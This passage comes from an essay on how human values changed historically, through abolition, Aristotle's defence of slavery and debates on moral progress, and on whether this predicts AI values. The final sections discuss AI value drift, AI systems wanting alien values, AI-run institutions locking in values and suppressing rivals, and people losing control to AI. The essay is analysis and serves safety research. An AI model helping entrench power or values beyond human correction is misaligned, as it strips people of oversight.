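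Brown said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that moral doubts about slavery were very old. Aristotle argued that some people were slaves by nature, probably because others had questioned slavery, and a long tradition in Roman law held that slavery went against natural law. In the 1500s the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged Spain's right to enslave the people it had conquered in the Americas. Slaves resisted and escaped whenever they could. But before the eighteenth century, Brown says, no movement of free people tried to end slavery everywhere. He doesn't find this surprising, because people rarely act on such doubts. He eats a lot of meat himself, for example, for reasons he considers indefensible.

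In his account, a political quarrel changed this. When American colonists demanded liberty in the 1770s, their British opponents called them hypocrites for owning slaves. The colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side meant to free anyone, but both had started to treat slavery as somebody's fault rather than as part of how the world worked. Owning slaves became a sign of bad character, so people could show good character by opposing slavery. After Britain lost the war, part of its elite wondered what had gone wrong with the empire. Quakers and evangelicals took up the cause, and Thomas Clarkson, the first person to think of a national public campaign against the slave trade, made it his life's work.

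Success in Parliament also took some luck. The 1807 ban followed the death of the prime minister, William Pitt, which brought several opponents of the trade into office for unrelated reasons. The 1833 vote followed an electoral reform that had little to do with slavery. But Brown thinks that although the movement was very unlikely to start, some kind of success became much more likely once it existed. For example, campaigners with a 10% chance at each of ten elections have about a 65% chance of winning at least once.

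MacAskill's best evidence is the Netherlands. It was arguably the first modern economy, and the Industrial Revolution could easily have started there, but Dutch petitions against slavery got almost no signatures. So wealth and trade were not enough to produce a mass movement. This is only one case, though, and a Dutch movement could have formed later if Britain had not gone first.

### Economic and moral explanations

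The best-known argument that abolition had deeper causes is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were on the rise. Research since the 1970s has badly damaged the claim about profits. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the historian Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* undercut a vital part of the thesis. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. Wyman-McCarthy notes that the claim about free-market ideas has held up better.

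Brown is unconvinced by a newer version of the argument, that slavery would not suit an economy of factories and offices. Brown points out that slaves did skilled work in many societies and helped to run the Roman Empire. Owners also kept slaves for sex, display and military service, and machines would not have removed those motives.

The first mass movement against slavery arose in the first industrial country, at about the time it industrialized. This is a striking coincidence, and Brown says the question is not settled. He rejects the idea that people turn against slavery as they grow richer, since Rome and the slaveholding powers of the eighteenth century were rich. But he thinks one could argue that the middle classes played a part, because they had enough money to take part in politics but not enough to own slaves, and they resented those who did.

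As a rough calculation, suppose that one antislavery movement in the 200 or so generations between the first states and the British campaign reflects a constant chance of 0.5% per generation. A world where no movement began in the 1780s would then have had only about a 5% chance of producing one in the next ten generations. If newspapers, elections and a large middle class had instead raised the chance to 20% per generation, the probability would have been about 89%. The long wait before 1780 shows that such movements were very unlikely in older societies, but it is much weaker evidence about modern ones. The Dutch case suggests that 20% may be too high, though it hardly supports a figure as low as 0.5%. MacAskill's even odds seem reasonable as an expression of ignorance.

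The philosopher Joshua Cohen proposed a moral explanation for the end of slavery. *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays by Joshua Cohen*, a review of his book, says he argues that slavery was unjust because it went against the slaves' well-being, autonomy and dignity. Those same facts led slaves to resist and other people to object, which made slavery harder to sustain. On this account, the injustice of slavery helped end it. In terms of the random walk, this is a weak pull that always acts in the same direction. The explanation fits the evidence that people fought slavery wherever it existed. It doesn't explain why the pull had so little effect for thousands of years and so much in the following century, which still requires an account like Brown's.

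Abolition also raises the question of whose values changed. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill writes as if changes of heart had ended slavery, and neglects revolution, war and payments to slaveholders. Slaves in Haiti freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791, and it took a civil war to end slavery in the United States. Slaves had presumably wanted freedom all along, so in these cases much of the change was in who had power. Schliesser also objects that the standard account exaggerates how universal slavery was, since many cultures didn't practice it. If so, rejecting slavery was less new to human values than to British politics.

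Force also explains much of the later spread of abolition. The British navy suppressed other nations' slave trading for decades, and European governments imposed abolition on their colonies. Of the 190 or so countries that now ban slavery, far fewer reached that decision independently. Abolition was also sometimes reversed. France ended slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it in 1802 and ended it again in 1848. In the 1940s Nazi Germany, an industrial country with a long tradition of moral philosophy, forced millions of people to work.

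Abolition depended on lucky events, but it wasn't random drift, because it also came about through arguments that people found convincing. In Britain, hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions after reading about the cruelty of the slave trade. As Brown points out, they had almost nothing to lose by signing, because the slaves and plantations were overseas. The people who did stand to lose mostly stayed unpersuaded, and Parliament paid the slaveholders £20 million in compensation. This is roughly what one would expect if moral arguments work mainly on people who have no stake in the matter.

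The campaign did change attitudes to related wrongs. Brown credits it with helping turn opinion against flogging in the navy, and he traces the nineteenth-century movement for women's rights directly to it. We would expect reasoning to spread this way, from one case to similar ones. This history also complicates theories that a growing concern with harm and fairness causes reform, because here the reform seems to have caused some of the concern. However, people extended the principle very selectively. Later in the century, European governments cited the fight against slavery as a reason for colonizing Africa, then used forced labor there themselves.

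## Whether earlier people would have accepted later values

How much values have changed is a separate question from whether earlier people would have accepted the change. They might have hated a small change, or chosen a large one if they had known more. The test here is endorsement on reflection, meaning the approval someone would give after learning the relevant facts and thinking it through.

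### Whose gladness counts

Hanson often defends change by pointing to our own existence. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson told Mowshowitz that we are here because our ancestors did not know how strange things would get and did not coordinate to prevent it. Most people are glad that the ancient Greeks never managed to fix human values permanently.

Carlsmith replies that this gladness proves nothing, because almost anyone is glad to have been created instead of someone with other values. He imagines that, by some horrible mistake, we fill the future with beings who want as much suffering as possible. They would also be glad that we had not controlled the future more, but their gladness would give us no reason to let this happen.

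He argues that it is better to ask whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make our values more Greek. One traditional answer is that they would, because Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong if we could explain why. On this view, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by Aristotle's own standards.

Hanson cannot easily give this answer, because he thinks reasoning did little to change values. He seems to hold that our values would horrify the Greeks even on reflection, and also that we should copy the Greeks in leaving the future alone. Carlsmith points out that this would likely lead to a future that would horrify us even on reflection. The more the Greeks would have disapproved of us, the more our history resembles a takeover by alien values, and the less comfort anyone can take from the resemblance. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates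 how horrified the Greeks or hunter-gatherers would be, even leaving aside our wealth.

This test is for people deciding how much to control their descendants' values, who have only their own values to decide with. They don't have to freeze their present opinions, since Carlsmith thinks they should leave room for changes they would approve of on reflection. The test also doesn't bind later people to earlier values. If Aristotle would never have stopped defending slavery, that is no reason to bring it back.

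The answer also depends on which Greeks we have in mind. The slaves of Athens already wanted to be free, but people can want freedom for themselves without opposing slavery. Pasion, an Athenian banker who had once been a slave, owned slaves.

### Aristotle's defense of slavery

Aristotle is a good test case because he wrote down his reasons. In *Politics*, he asks whether anyone is a slave by nature or whether all slavery goes against nature. He answers that some people are slaves by nature because they can follow another person's reasoning but lack enough reason of their own. He argues that they are better off with a master, just as tame animals are better off under human rule, and that such a master and slave are friends with a common interest. Other people, such as prisoners of war, may be slaves only by law. He writes that master and slave have no such friendship or common interest where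 slavery rests merely on law and force.

*Aristotle on natural slavery* (Heath 2008) argues that Aristotle believed non-Greeks in general, and so most of humanity, were natural slaves. But Aristotle knew that the Egyptians had invented mathematics and that Xerxes had organized an invasion of Greece, so he can't have thought that foreigners were unable to reason. Heath suggests that Aristotle thought natural slaves could work out how to reach a particular goal, but could not weigh all their goals together well enough to live a good life. Aristotle blamed this on an excess or lack of spirit, which he thought came from the environment.

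The table divides the defense into its main claims.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What modern knowledge does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Some people cannot direct their own lives well | Factual | Leaves it true of a few people, but of no whole nation |
| Most non-Greeks are like this | Factual | Refutes it |
| Such people are better off with an owner | Partly factual | Counts heavily against it |
| Citizens need leisure, and this requires slaves | Mostly factual | Refutes the part about slaves |
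| It is just to own someone who is better off owned | Moral | Leaves it standing |
| Naturally superior people should rule inferior ones | Moral | Leaves it standing |

If Aristotle gave up the second claim, he would have to condemn nearly all Greek slavery by his own distinction, because that slavery would rest on law and force. He also wrote that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, and power looms now do roughly that. So there is a good case that he would accept abolition.

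But he could do so and still hold both moral claims. Heath says that nobody fits Aristotle's description of a natural slave, and that it would be unjust to enslave such people even if they existed. Someone who agreed only with the first point would oppose the enslavement of foreigners, but might still think that a person with severe brain damage could rightly be someone's property. Church Life Journal's *Aristotle's Irredeemable Ableism* similarly distinguishes Aristotle's belief that the brain's main function is to cool the blood, which we easily forgive, from his defense of natural slavery, which is a moral error as well as a factual one.

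Aristotle's own interests may have influenced even his factual errors. *Aristotle on Natural Slavery* (El Nabolsy, 2019) argues that the evidence available at the time should have led him to doubt that all non-Greeks were natural slaves. Aristotle owned slaves, and in his ideal city slaves or subject foreigners would do the farming so that citizens had leisure for politics and virtue. El Nabolsy concludes that Aristotle could not treat the existence of natural slaves as an open question. Heath thinks such explanations are too easy to come up with to tell us much. *Rethinking Natural Slavery in Aristotle* (Borçin, 2024) cites Wayne Ambler, who reads Aristotle as hinting that actual slaves rarely or never meet his standards for natural slavery.

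If El Nabolsy is right, more facts might not have changed Aristotle's mind about slavery, because he could have found new reasons for the same conclusion. We could stipulate that reflection includes setting aside self-interest, and an Aristotle who did that would probably agree with us. But the more of his actual character we remove, the less we can learn from his agreement about what the Greeks valued.

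### A visitor from the ancient world

According to Lantz, Mowshowitz thinks most ancient people would come to approve of much of the present. He imagines bringing an average Greek or Egyptian into today's world. Once the shock passed, the visitor would notice the longer lives, better houses and lack of disease. The visitor would find our values a "mixed bag" but on reflection would accept most of them, including the rejection of slavery. He excepts some people with strong religious beliefs, who might think any change was bad.

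Hanson replied that the visitors would still object to several things. People today no longer worship the old gods, honor their family lineages or respect their elders. They talk back to authority, indulge themselves, have more sexual partners, and care more about romance and less about devotion to family. Many visitors would also dislike how thoroughly we command and destroy nature.

He also suggested separating gains in power from changes in values. Suppose a visitor rates his own world at 50 out of 100, ours at 70, and a world with our wealth and his values at 90. The visitor prefers our world to his own, but he thinks the change in values made it 20 points worse. If we asked him only whether he liked the modern world, he would say yes because of our wealth, and we would wrongly conclude that he approved of our values.

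Mowshowitz answered that most of the old practices had been necessary for prosperity and social order. People who kept them for practical reasons could drop them once those reasons no longer applied, as with the worship of Apollo. That might satisfy someone who obeyed his elders because they knew when to plant, but not a father who thinks that sons simply owe him obedience. Ending slavery gave slaves something they badly wanted, and facts about their suffering and abilities strongly support it. When the young stop deferring to the old, they gain freedom and their parents lose authority and perhaps company, and no fact shows whether the gain or the loss matters more. Mowshowitz is probably right about many kinds of cruelty, and Hanson about much of family life.

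The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed a similar case with Hanson, based on a Rebecca Goldstein novel in which Plato visits the modern world. Aaronson guessed that Plato might be disoriented at first but would find our world ordinary after ten years. Hanson likewise told Mowshowitz that people might come to approve of strange futures they would reject if they only heard about them.

However, getting used to something doesn't mean endorsing it on reflection. A modern person who spent ten years in a rich Athenian household might come to find slavery ordinary. If Athenians and modern people would each adapt to the other's society, that shows only that people conform. It would be stronger evidence of endorsement if Athenians came to accept our values but we did not come to accept theirs.

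### Huemer's argument from moral truth

If there are moral truths and later values are closer to them, anyone who reflected well enough should eventually accept those values. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that history supports this view. He thinks attitudes to war, torture, slavery, votes for women, racial segregation and colonial rule have all moved toward liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion.

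He gives three reasons to think the trend is not random: the changes fit together, they have continued in the same direction for centuries, and they have reached nearly every society. Genetic change is far too slow to explain shifts such as the end of American segregation laws in the 1960s. Separate economic explanations would make it a coincidence that the changes went in the same direction. Even if industry made slavery unprofitable, we would still need separate explanations for women's suffrage and the end of judicial torture.

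In Huemer's account, people can grasp some moral truths by reason, much as they grasp mathematical ones, but emotion, culture and self-interest mislead them. A few people in each generation are less biased than the rest and recognize slightly more of these truths. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Reformers like him tend to argue better than their opponents and to have more influence, so society's values shift a little, and the next reformers start from there. If this is right, a single conversation with Aristotle might not persuade him, even though a series of smaller steps would have brought the Greeks to our view.

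The historical record does not fully support this argument. Strimling and colleagues found falling support for giving legal immigrants equal rights and falling acceptance of adultery, although Huemer says it is difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberalism. He even uses adultery as an example of liberalization, but he is comparing execution with divorce, so penalties may have softened over the centuries while disapproval has recently grown. Huemer also assumes that early societies began with very bad moral beliefs. If many foragers rejected bosses and their farming descendants accepted kings and slavery, then people lost part of what he considers moral knowledge for thousands of years. Societies and reform movements also influenced one another, so their agreement is less of a coincidence than he suggests.

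Hanson replied to Huemer in *Testing Moral Progress* that if people were rationally learning moral truths, change should speed up only when they get more relevant experience or think more. Countries should also learn from one another, so moral learning could not explain much of the difference between them at any one time. And opinion should not move in a predictable direction. A perfectly rational person might give a 30% chance that slavery is wrong, and know that tomorrow's argument will move this to either 60% or zero. The two outcomes must then be equally likely, because anyone who expects to be more convinced tomorrow should already be more convinced today.

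This last point works only against perfectly rational learners. Huemer's reformers are biased and move in small steps, so we would expect a steady trend. Hanson's evidence about wealth is harder to answer. He reports that one of the two main factors on which national values differ is strongly correlated with average wealth. Nations move along this factor as they grow richer, and move suddenly when their wealth rises suddenly. Huemer objected that rich aristocrats in the past were not liberal, but a society's wealth can have different effects from a person's. For example, rich people save more than poor people, but rich societies don't save more than poor ones. But wealth cannot be the whole explanation, since Rome and the Dutch Republic were rich and produced no mass movement against slavery.

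One can also accept moral progress without accepting Huemer's moral truths. *Moral Teleology* does so, arguing that cultural evolution explains the progress and moral realism cannot.

### Street's challenge to reflection

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) doubts that reflection could lead people to moral truths independent of all their attitudes. She argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. Animals that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, left few descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that killing another man's children was called for, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

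Anyone who believes in independent moral truths must then say how those truths are related to natural selection. If there is no relation, our values could match the truth only by luck. The alternative is that selection favored ancestors who could see moral truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that valuing one's children led people to feed and protect them, which left more descendants whether or not the value was true.

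One could reply that reflection corrects the distortions evolution introduced. Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed human values, but points out that people can test a value only against their other values and the facts. If selection distorted all their values, they are sorting "contaminated materials with contaminated tools". Huemer thinks liberal values look like corrections, because equal concern for strangers is the opposite of what genes and culture would encourage. Street could answer that people were extending a sympathy they had evolved to feel for relatives and friends. *Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune, 2011) argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a certain normative claim is true and the other if it is false, so the dilemma adds nothing to their existing worries about moral knowledge.

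Street's point that reflection starts from the values a person already has is useful here, however that dispute is settled. Aristotle thought that natural mastery should benefit the slave as well as the master, and that force alone did not give them a common interest. A modern critic of slavery could build on both beliefs. But someone who cared nothing for the slave's interests might learn every relevant fact, reason perfectly and still feel no need to change.

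People who have much in common may still end up disagreeing. Carlsmith calls strong convergence among humans a "convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Some of his friends would accept a future of perfect experiences inside a simulation, which others would find worthless. He also compares two kinds of utilitarian with very similar backgrounds. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care about preventing suffering and might prefer an empty universe. They would agree about most things in ordinary life, but that does not show what either would endorse in an unfamiliar future.

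### Morality in safe conditions

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer an evolutionary account that leaves more room for progress. They argue that humans evolved a flexible moral psychology. When strangers seem likely to bring disease, violence or competition for scarce food, people tend to limit their concern to their own group. In safer conditions, they can extend it to foreigners and even to animals. Buchanan and Powell compare this inclusive morality to a luxury good because it depends on wealth, health, peace and institutions that make cooperation safe.

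This would help explain why inclusive morality spread so late and why it can collapse. People can become hostile to outsiders even without a real threat. Nazi propaganda, for example, could provoke this hostility by describing Jews as vermin and carriers of disease. In Buchanan and Powell's account, people need to reason about their norms as well as be safe, and good conditions make it easier for them to act on their conclusions.

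The account makes it harder to say what an Athenian would approve of on reflection, because the answer may depend on his circumstances. During the plague of 430 BCE, with a Spartan army outside the walls, he might have thought our concern for foreigners suicidal. After a few quiet years in modern Athens, he might share it. We usually trust calm judgment more than frightened judgment, which favors the second verdict. But a Spartan could say that comfort had made the Athenian soft, and we might reject some of our own values after a few years of famine.

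### Whether every age prefers its own values

A skeptic can explain the appearance of progress without any of these theories. In Schwitzgebel's random walk, people see progress only because they judge the past by present values. Suppose each of his 26 values moves randomly by 0.05 per generation. People's values will typically be a distance of 0.81 from those of their ancestors ten generations ago, and 1.61 from those of their ancestors forty generations ago. The further back people look, the worse their ancestors will seem, and they may take this for steady progress. The ancestors of forty generations ago, judging by their own values, would see a decline of the same size.

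Huemer admits that many cultures have wrongly thought themselves special, but says that some may be. Ours, for example, has science, which is why we know the age of the Earth and the mythmakers of other cultures did not. The comparison is weaker for morality, because people from any culture can check whether a vaccine works, but there is no similar test of whether a culture has correctly understood justice.

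However, people in some ages have thought their own morals worse than those of the past. Mastroianni and Gilbert found that for as long as pollsters have asked, most Americans have said morality is getting worse. Around 700 BCE, the Greek poet Hesiod described a fall from a golden race to his own race of iron, and wished he had been born at another time. Confucius looked back to the early Zhou kings. But these people admired their ancestors by the standards of their own day, so the skeptic is right that people judge with the values they have.

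This is a good reason to distrust our praise of ourselves, but it does not undermine Carlsmith's question, which is about what the Greeks would conclude by their own standards. If Aristotle would have condemned the slavery around him once he learned that foreigners could run their own lives, that judgment would not depend on our high opinion of ourselves.

### What would count as evidence

We can't ask ancient Greeks whether they would have accepted later values, but dissent in their own time is one of several kinds of evidence. Aristotle mentions people who thought slavery unjust because it existed only by law, and jurists who objected to enslaving prisoners of war. Greek ideas were enough to reach that conclusion without modern science. But El Nabolsy notes that none of the ancient thinkers who recognized that slavery was unjust called for its abolition. We know of no comparable group of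 Greeks who thought that children should stop respecting their parents.

We can also look at people who have lived in two societies. In 1753 Benjamin Franklin wrote that Native American children raised by colonists went back to their own people if they got the chance, and that English colonists whom Native Americans had captured young often returned to their captors after their families had ransomed them. Franklin had a point to make about the burdens of civilized life, and many of the captives had grown up in Native American families. But if he was even roughly right, we should not assume that everyone who knows both ways of life will choose the more modern one.

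What people keep after outside pressure ends is also evidence of whether they accepted a change. Colonies where European governments had imposed abolition did not make slavery legal again after independence. This suggests some acceptance, though other countries would have punished them for restoring it. In Mauritania, which abolished slavery only in 1981, some people still hold slaves. Albania's blood feuds, by contrast, came back after communism, so decades of suppression had not persuaded everyone.

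Experiments can directly test how reflection changes people's views, but only in living people. The political scientist James Fishkin brings together random samples of citizens, gives them balanced information and time to talk, and surveys them before and after. In 2019, about 500 American voters met this way for a long weekend, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer on several divisive issues, including immigration. This is some evidence that reflection can reduce disagreement, but the participants all came from one country and had only a few days.

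A stronger test would use people from very different societies and vary the order of the arguments. Half might hear the case for obeying one's elders before the case for personal freedom, and the other half might hear them in the reverse order. If both halves ended up with similar views, we could say with more confidence what people would endorse on reflection. If their final views depended on which case they heard first, there might be no single answer to what Aristotle would have approved of.

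## How much of the human record carries over to AI

Even a complete account of how human values changed would help us predict AI values only if similar causes act on AI systems. Humans inherit similar brains, depend on one another, replace each generation slowly, copy values imperfectly and live in competing groups. AI systems share only some of these features.

### Hanson's case for continuity

Hanson thinks the similarities matter most. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he says AI systems will literally be our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person shape their own and their descendants' behavior. For billions of years these were mostly in DNA, but he thinks that for at least the last ten thousand years most human "genes" have been in culture. Companies want AI systems that can share our world, so they give these systems tendencies to express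 and value things like laughter, friendship, law and democracy. When those systems help build better ones, they will tend to pass these traits on.

He compares people who fear AI to people who would ban space travel because the inhabitants of space might one day dominate the Earth. Nobody lives in space yet, and everyone who does in the future will descend from people on Earth, so he sees no rival group to oppose.

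He also told Grace that AI systems would acquire values much as children do. In Lantz's paraphrase, adults pressure children to act as if they shared adult values, and eventually the children do share them. Companies have a commercial reason to put the same pressure on AI systems. Hanson complained to Aaronson that people compare the strangest AI systems of the far future with the humans of today. He thinks it would be fair to compare AI systems with humans of the same date, and he expects the first AI systems to be a lot like us.

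Hanson's argument relies heavily on how he defines descent. He counts an AI system as our descendant if it carries what shapes our behavior, but the dispute is over whether it will carry our values. A system could predict perfectly how friends talk without caring about anyone. When Hanson said that AI systems could inherit choices such as democracy over autocracy, Mowshowitz answered that nobody knows how to make them do so. Hanson also calls it "a huge evolutionary mistake" to fight one's descendants, but people often do things that natural selection would not favor, such as using contraception, without thinking they have made a mistake.

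### Yudkowsky and Soares on the origins of kindness

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI systems will probably want things alien to us. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to the book, they suggest that kindness began as a shortcut in primate brains. Our ancestors needed to predict who would help or betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each primate could use its own brain as a model of the others' because they were so similar. The machinery for imagining another mind was not fully separate from the primate's own feelings, which is why people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe.

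An AI system does not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people as beings unlike itself. It might learn to predict that someone will wince without having any similar reaction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a robot arm, which can do the work of a human arm without having blood.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think timing mattered, because humans needed allies before they could reason explicitly about every alliance, and so evolved general feelings of goodwill. Aliens who were better at mathematics when they began to live in groups might have evolved one feeling for relatives who share 50% of their genes and another for those who share 12.5%, and dealt with everyone else by explicit agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about beings like us. They think an AI system is even less likely to develop such concern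 spontaneously.

Accidents of culture also shaped human values. Yudkowsky and Soares give Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people equal, some of the credit for ending slavery. They suggest this belief spread partly because it moved Christians to send out missionaries. A different species would have reacted differently to the same events, and its later history would have diverged further from ours. This is why they don't expect good results from raising an AI like a child.

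The history of abolition partly supports them. Quakers and evangelicals were prominent in the British campaign, but Christians had owned slaves for centuries, and Brown gives a large role to a political quarrel. The moral rules that Curry and colleagues found in 60 societies also suggest that people don't need any particular religion to value helping relatives or returning favors. But the people in all those societies have the same kind of brain, so the societies count as a single case when we ask what other minds would value.

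The argument about brains is less decisive for language models, because they learn from enormous amounts of text written by people who feel sympathy. This training might produce something that works like sympathy, or only an ability to describe it. Experiments on existing systems are better evidence about this than the history of primates.

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replied that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument proves too much. In his paraphrase, they say that how a mind evolved or was trained is little help in predicting what it will want in new circumstances. For example, it would have been hard to predict that humans would like ice cream. Hanson points out that human descendants will also change through selection and training, so by the same reasoning we would have to expect them to be joyless and to kill anyone weaker than themselves. He suspects that Yudkowsky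 and Soares don't worry about this because they think culture matters little compared with DNA.

In the comments on a repost of Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argued that the taste for ice cream was predictable. Animals evolve detectors for useful things such as sugar, and a detector that checks only a few features will also respond to substitutes that did not exist when it evolved. Erich Grunewald answered that this argument works for sweeteners but not for poetry, chess or monasticism. He thought developers might be able to predict that an AI system's goals would go wrong in new situations, but often not how.

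### Inherited biology

Garfinkel suspects that biology biases human values but need not bias AI values, which puts him between these two positions. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, makes a similar point. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, he attributes the values that all cultures share partly to the similarity of human brains, which evolve slowly. Programmers can change a computer's goals and architecture much faster, so he expects advanced AI to speed up value drift unless people make vigorous efforts to prevent it.

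In the earlier random-walk model, values spread about six times as far over 400 generations without a pull as with one. If biology supplies the pull, the values of AI systems without it could drift much further, even if they changed no faster at each step.

Hanson asked Aaronson why AI systems, which will start on the same path as us, would drift away if humans would not. Starting near us would keep their values close to ours only for a while. Without a pull, a value in that model would typically move 0.5 in 100 steps, or a quarter of the scale. Those steps would take 2,500 years if each were a human generation, but only 50 years if a new generation of AI systems appeared every six months.

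However, developers could create a similar pull by training every new system to meet the same standard. This pull would last only as long as they kept the standard and could tell whether a system really met it. The human pull may not be permanent either, because genetic engineering could change the brains that produce it. In the very long run, Hanson may be right that human descendants will have no firmer core of values than AI systems.

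### Dependence on other people

Even powerful people have always needed others. A bully in a forager band slept near armed people who could kill him, and a king needed farmers and soldiers. This dependence did not prevent terrible values, as the history of slavery shows, but it was hard for anyone to act on their values for long without other people's cooperation.

AI systems also depend on people at first, for chips, electricity and customers. Another comment on the repost of Hanson's essay quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI systems to dogs. Breeders control which dogs reproduce and have mostly chosen friendly ones. Boudry thinks AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, because people decide which ones to develop and release, and people want cooperative ones. But his comparison is reassuring only while people keep that control, and they may lose it as AI systems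 do more to design their successors.

AI could also change human values by making people less dependent on one another. Duvenaud argued in his interview with Wiblin that once AI can do everything people do at a lower cost, citizens will cost a government more than they contribute. Their only remaining influence would be political activism, and governments that restricted civil liberties might have an advantage. He thinks people could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what it was told. If so, human history would be a poor guide to future human values too, because rulers in the past always needed people.

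### Slow generations and imperfect copying

*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, by the research organization Forethought, says that death naturally limits how long values persist, because even entrenched values eventually change as new generations replace old ones. This takes decades, whereas a company can replace an AI system within months or keep the same one running indefinitely.

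Children also copy their elders imperfectly, but in a large population most of the errors cancel out. Copying an AI system exactly adds no new errors, but it can spread an existing one to every copy at once. If a company makes 10,000 exact copies of a system with an error of 0.05, their average is off by the full 0.05, a hundred times as much as if 10,000 people had each made an independent error of that size.

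### A decade with 500 years of change

Hanson forecasts a fiftyfold acceleration in the economy. If values kept pace, a decade would bring 500 years' worth of change in them. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, he also imagines a decade with a thousand years of cultural change, which would take a hundredfold acceleration.

At fifty times its present rate of growth, the world economy would double about 33 times in a decade. It has doubled fewer than 30 times since the Paleolithic ended, even if we generously assume that it has grown at the present rate since industrialization began. So if values changed by a fixed amount with each doubling, that decade would bring more change than the whole period since the first farms. But growth probably could not continue at that rate for a full decade, because the economy would become about 10 billion times larger.

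Values would keep pace only if they responded to growth rather than to time. Children would still take as long to grow up, and generations would still replace one another slowly, so most of the change would have to come from adults changing their minds at a speed nobody has observed. At fifty times the median rate that Strimling and colleagues measured, an opinion would go from 1% support to 99% in about nine years. AI systems don't have this limit, because developers can retrain them as often as they like.

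The changes would also have to accumulate. If values keep moving in one direction, fifty times as many steps take them fifty times as far. In a random walk, they go only about seven times as far (the square root of 50), and if something pulls them strongly back toward a particular point, they may hardly go any further.

Finally, growth would have to affect the lives of those whose values we are asking about. Hanson told Mowshowitz that most economic change now happens out of most people's sight, whereas a century ago the same rate of change moved people from farms to cities. He also said that change would not outrun our ability to adapt. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said he meant the dominant actors in the economy. If those are AI systems, change could still outrun people's ability to adapt.

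Hanson (2012), in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, argued that fears about AI follow mainly from accelerating change, which increases conflict between generations. In his later reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he doubted that clock time matters compared with the number of events the creatures involved live through. For fast-thinking AI systems, a decade might include as much discussion and experience as five human centuries. But a person who is 30 when that decade begins will be only 40 when it ends, and will have to live with the result.

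Aaronson gave more weight to speed. He thought people could accept a change of 1% per generation even if the eventual result was very different, while a sudden takeover would give them little chance to influence what replaced them. If each generation keeps 99% of the previous one's values, half of the original values will be gone after about 1,700 years. At fifty times the speed, losing half would take about 35 years, well within one lifetime.

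Speed also makes mistakes harder to correct. Hanson writes in *Fear Change* that change can be good when people check that each change makes them better off, but that the harms may take a while to appear. If the harm from a new value took 20 years to appear and change were fifty times faster, a thousand years' worth of further change would happen before anyone noticed.

### How AI could stop values from changing

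AI could also end value drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it technically feasible to lock in an institution's values. The institution would have to store those values without loss, act on them faithfully and defend itself against anyone who wanted to change them.

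Storage is the easiest part of preserving values. Writing preserves only a little of what its authors thought, and we cannot ask the people who wrote the Bible about new technologies. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind that understood its founders' values and could answer questions about new cases. It could also keep many copies and correct any damaged ones by majority vote. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of damage between checks, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and the majority of nine about once in 80 million. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would have to keep the copies in many places so that a single earthquake could not destroy most of them.

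It is harder to make sure AI systems keep acting on the stored values. They have to learn about the world, and learning might change what they want, especially if their values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision and telling it only what it needs to know. The institution could also ask many systems with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority. That would remove random drift, but it wouldn't help if the same experience changed them all in the same way. A very cautious institution might then ban such experiences, and in the extreme case stop all philosophy that could change anyone's values.

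The last requirement is power. Finnveden and colleagues think that an already dominant institution could use loyal AI systems to watch for rivals and stop them from building dangerous weapons. It would not have to fear coups, because it would no longer depend on human soldiers and officials. This may matter more than the end of aging. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

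"AGI and Lock-in" concludes that an institution run by advanced AI could preserve and pursue a fixed set of values for at least millions of years. The paper claims only that this is feasible, and it assumes that people can first get AI systems to hold the intended values. But even a small yearly chance of lock-in, such as one in 1,000, would add up to about 50% over 700 years.

Tomasik is more doubtful that values can be preserved. He quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI system is almost certain to go wrong if it changes itself a billion times without proving that each change is safe. Even if each change had only a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the system's values, the chance of at least one corruption would be about 63%. Such safety proofs seem very hard to find for systems that learn from data. Fresh copies of the original system might catch some errors, but they would have to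 judge successors far more capable than themselves.

### Selection and continued competition

The lock-in argument is weaker if no institution is dominant. Tomasik quotes a 2018 essay in which Hanson considers AI systems with "protected values", which designers store redundantly and shield from changes elsewhere in the system. Hanson thinks these values may drift internally much less than human values do, but that competition would still change which values are common.

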